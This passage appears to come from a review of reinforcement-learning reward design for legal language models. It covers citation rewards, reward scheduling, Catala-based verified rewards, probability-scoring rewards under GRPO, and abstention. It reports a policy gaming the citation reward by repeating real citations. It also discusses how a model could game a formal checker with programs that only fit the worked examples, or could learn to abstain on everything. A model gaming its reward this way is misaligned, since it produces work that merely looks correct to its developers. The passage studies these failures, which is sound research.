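|---|---|---|---|
| Citation reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
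| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

With the reward always on, the policy learned to repeat real citations. At the start, about 1.46 of its 3.18 citations per answer were invented. If it had still invented 1.46 per answer but made 12.46 citations in total, the reward would have risen to about 0.88. Repetition alone could explain most of the increase in reward, although this estimate is rough because it combines averages.

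Counting each provision only once would remove the benefit of repetition. The policy could still cite real statutes that are irrelevant to the case, and the check would still reject an accurate paraphrase. Checking citations against those in the court's judgment would test relevance but reject valid alternatives. In LEGIT, Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that courts cite for the same rule, though each judgment cites only one or two.

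The scheduling method keeps the main rewards on and adds six extra rewards one at a time, including those for format, style and real citations. It regularly tests the policy on a separate development set. If the best score doesn't improve by a chosen minimum over several tests, the method drops the current extra reward, restores the best checkpoint saved while that reward was active, and moves on to the next reward.

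On a benchmark of Chinese cases, the fine-tuned model averaged 0.767 before reinforcement learning, 0.768 after training with the main rewards alone, 0.767 with all the extra rewards on at once, and 0.779 with the schedule. The one-point advantage over the main rewards is modest, since changing the order of the extra rewards moved scores by up to 0.6 points in other runs. The method relies on the development set to detect when an extra reward has stopped helping. If the answer keys in that set share the reward's errors, the software may keep a harmful reward.

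### Formally verified law

Heydari and Leowald propose translating legal rules into a programming language and using an automatic checker to supply rewards. Their language extends Catala, which represents a statute as a general rule with exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two apply, it reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor any exception applies, it reports a gap.

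German deadlines are one of their examples. Suppose a person has one month to respond to a letter. If it arrives on 31 March 2026, the period ends on 30 April, because April has no 31st day. If it arrives on 1 April, the period would end on 1 May, but that is a public holiday before a weekend, so the deadline moves to Monday 4 May. A program can calculate both dates reliably. But if someone put the letter through the door late on the evening of 31 March, a person first has to decide whether it counts as arriving that day or on 1 April.

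Using a language model to translate the statute into code also involves interpretation. The checker can prove that the program handles every input, contains no conflicts and satisfies stated constraints, such as a rule that a deadline never falls before the event that triggers it. A program that ended every one-month period a day early would still satisfy that constraint. To catch such mistakes, the developers must compare the program's results with worked examples from legal commentaries, or have experts read the code alongside the statute. Software can generate more test inputs, but someone still has to determine what the law requires in each case.

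For flexible standards, the checker can guarantee even less. US courts consider five factors when deciding whether an activity has a substantial effect on interstate commerce. The program records whether each factor supports federal regulation, opposes it or is neutral. The checker can verify that an analysis covers all five factors in the right order, but a language model classifies each factor. An analysis could therefore pass every check and still be wrong about whether an activity is economic.

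The proposed reward gives full marks to a translation that passes the checker and the tests, partial credit to one that has valid types but fails some constraints, and nothing to one with invalid types. Heydari and Leowald's claim that the checker's verdict is a perfect reward signal that a model can't game is true only of what the checker proves. A model might write a program that returns the expected results for the worked examples but is wrong elsewhere, or a trivial one that earns partial credit. Their full proposal also scores a program by translating it back into ordinary language and comparing it with the statute, which could introduce more errors.

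Heydari and Leowald have not benchmarked this training, so there is no evidence yet on how well it would work. They cite a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala with valid syntax 88.8% of the time, but valid code can still encode the wrong rule. They also note that Catala helped find an error in France's software for calculating family benefits. The approach looks most promising for deadlines, taxes and benefits, where the rules leave little to judgment and experts can supply worked examples.

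They expect its scope to grow as courts settle more questions, and cite the dredge case as an example of a precedent settling one. The Supreme Court's reversal shows that a higher court can unsettle the question again. In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, many judges didn't apply the cap that the law seemed to require, so the output of a correct formal program would differ from many actual court orders.

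### Questions without an agreed answer

When judges would disagree about a case, a developer could reward the policy for predicting how they would split. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a possible source of such predictions. It trains separate models on the past decisions of individual judges and compares their results on the same case.

A developer can also train a policy to estimate the split from ordinary court records, with one ruling per case. The policy states a probability q that the plaintiff wins and receives

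reward = 1 − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the plaintiff won and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of judges would rule for the plaintiff in cases of a certain kind. The average reward is 0.79 if the policy says 0.7, and 0.70 if it says 1. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward would instead favour predicting a win for the plaintiff every time.

Standard GRPO would undo this incentive. When the policy's q is about 0.7, the reward pushes it up with a strength of 0.6 if the plaintiff won and down with a strength of 1.4 if the plaintiff lost. If plaintiffs win 70% of such cases, these pushes balance on average, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4. But dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the two pushes about equally strong, so the more frequent upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and q drifts towards 1. A version without that division, such as Dr. GRPO, avoids this. The policy also needs many similar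 cases and few repetitions, or it may memorise individual rulings.

Even an accurate forecast may be the wrong target. If judges treat a sympathetic defendant more leniently, the policy will get more reward by doing the same. That is useful to a lawyer estimating the chance of winning, but not to someone who wants to know what the law requires.

Training can reward the quality of a legal argument without deciding which side should win. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that people often disagree about which of two responses is better overall but agree about their specific qualities. When raters compared two drafts of a business agreement, their agreement was 0.43 on which was better overall, the same as a four-to-three split among seven people, and 1 on specific attributes. For a disputed legal question, the criteria could include whether the response identifies the governing test, cites real and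 relevant authorities, and presents the best argument for each side.

However, a model can argue well and still predict the wrong decision. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared human ratings of how comprehensive models' reasoning was with whether the models correctly predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The correlation was 0.08 across 60 answers, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Three language models also graded the reasoning and agreed with each other far more than the human graders did, but this consistency isn't evidence that they can replace people.

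LEGIT found a strong relationship between the quality of the reasoning and the accuracy of the final order. But LEGIT scored the reasoning partly on whether it reached the court's conclusions on each issue, so the scoring itself creates some of that relationship.

A policy could also learn to abstain by answering that the law is unsettled. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 0.6. The policy should then answer only if it has more than a 60% chance of matching the key. That chance can be low because judges disagree or because the policy hasn't learned the law, and the reward is the same in both cases. A weak policy might start abstaining on everything, which would leave GRPO with no differences in reward to train on.

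A safer approach would reward abstention only where there is separate evidence of a dispute, such as conflicting decisions by courts of equal rank or a conflict reported by a formal program. Even then, a client usually needs more than "the law is unsettled". The most useful answer would probably set out the settled points, argue both sides of the disputed one and estimate how courts would rule. Developers could check the settled points against statutes and precedents, grade the arguments with criteria that lawyers agree on, and score the estimate against later decisions. None of the legal training experiments described here has tested that combination.
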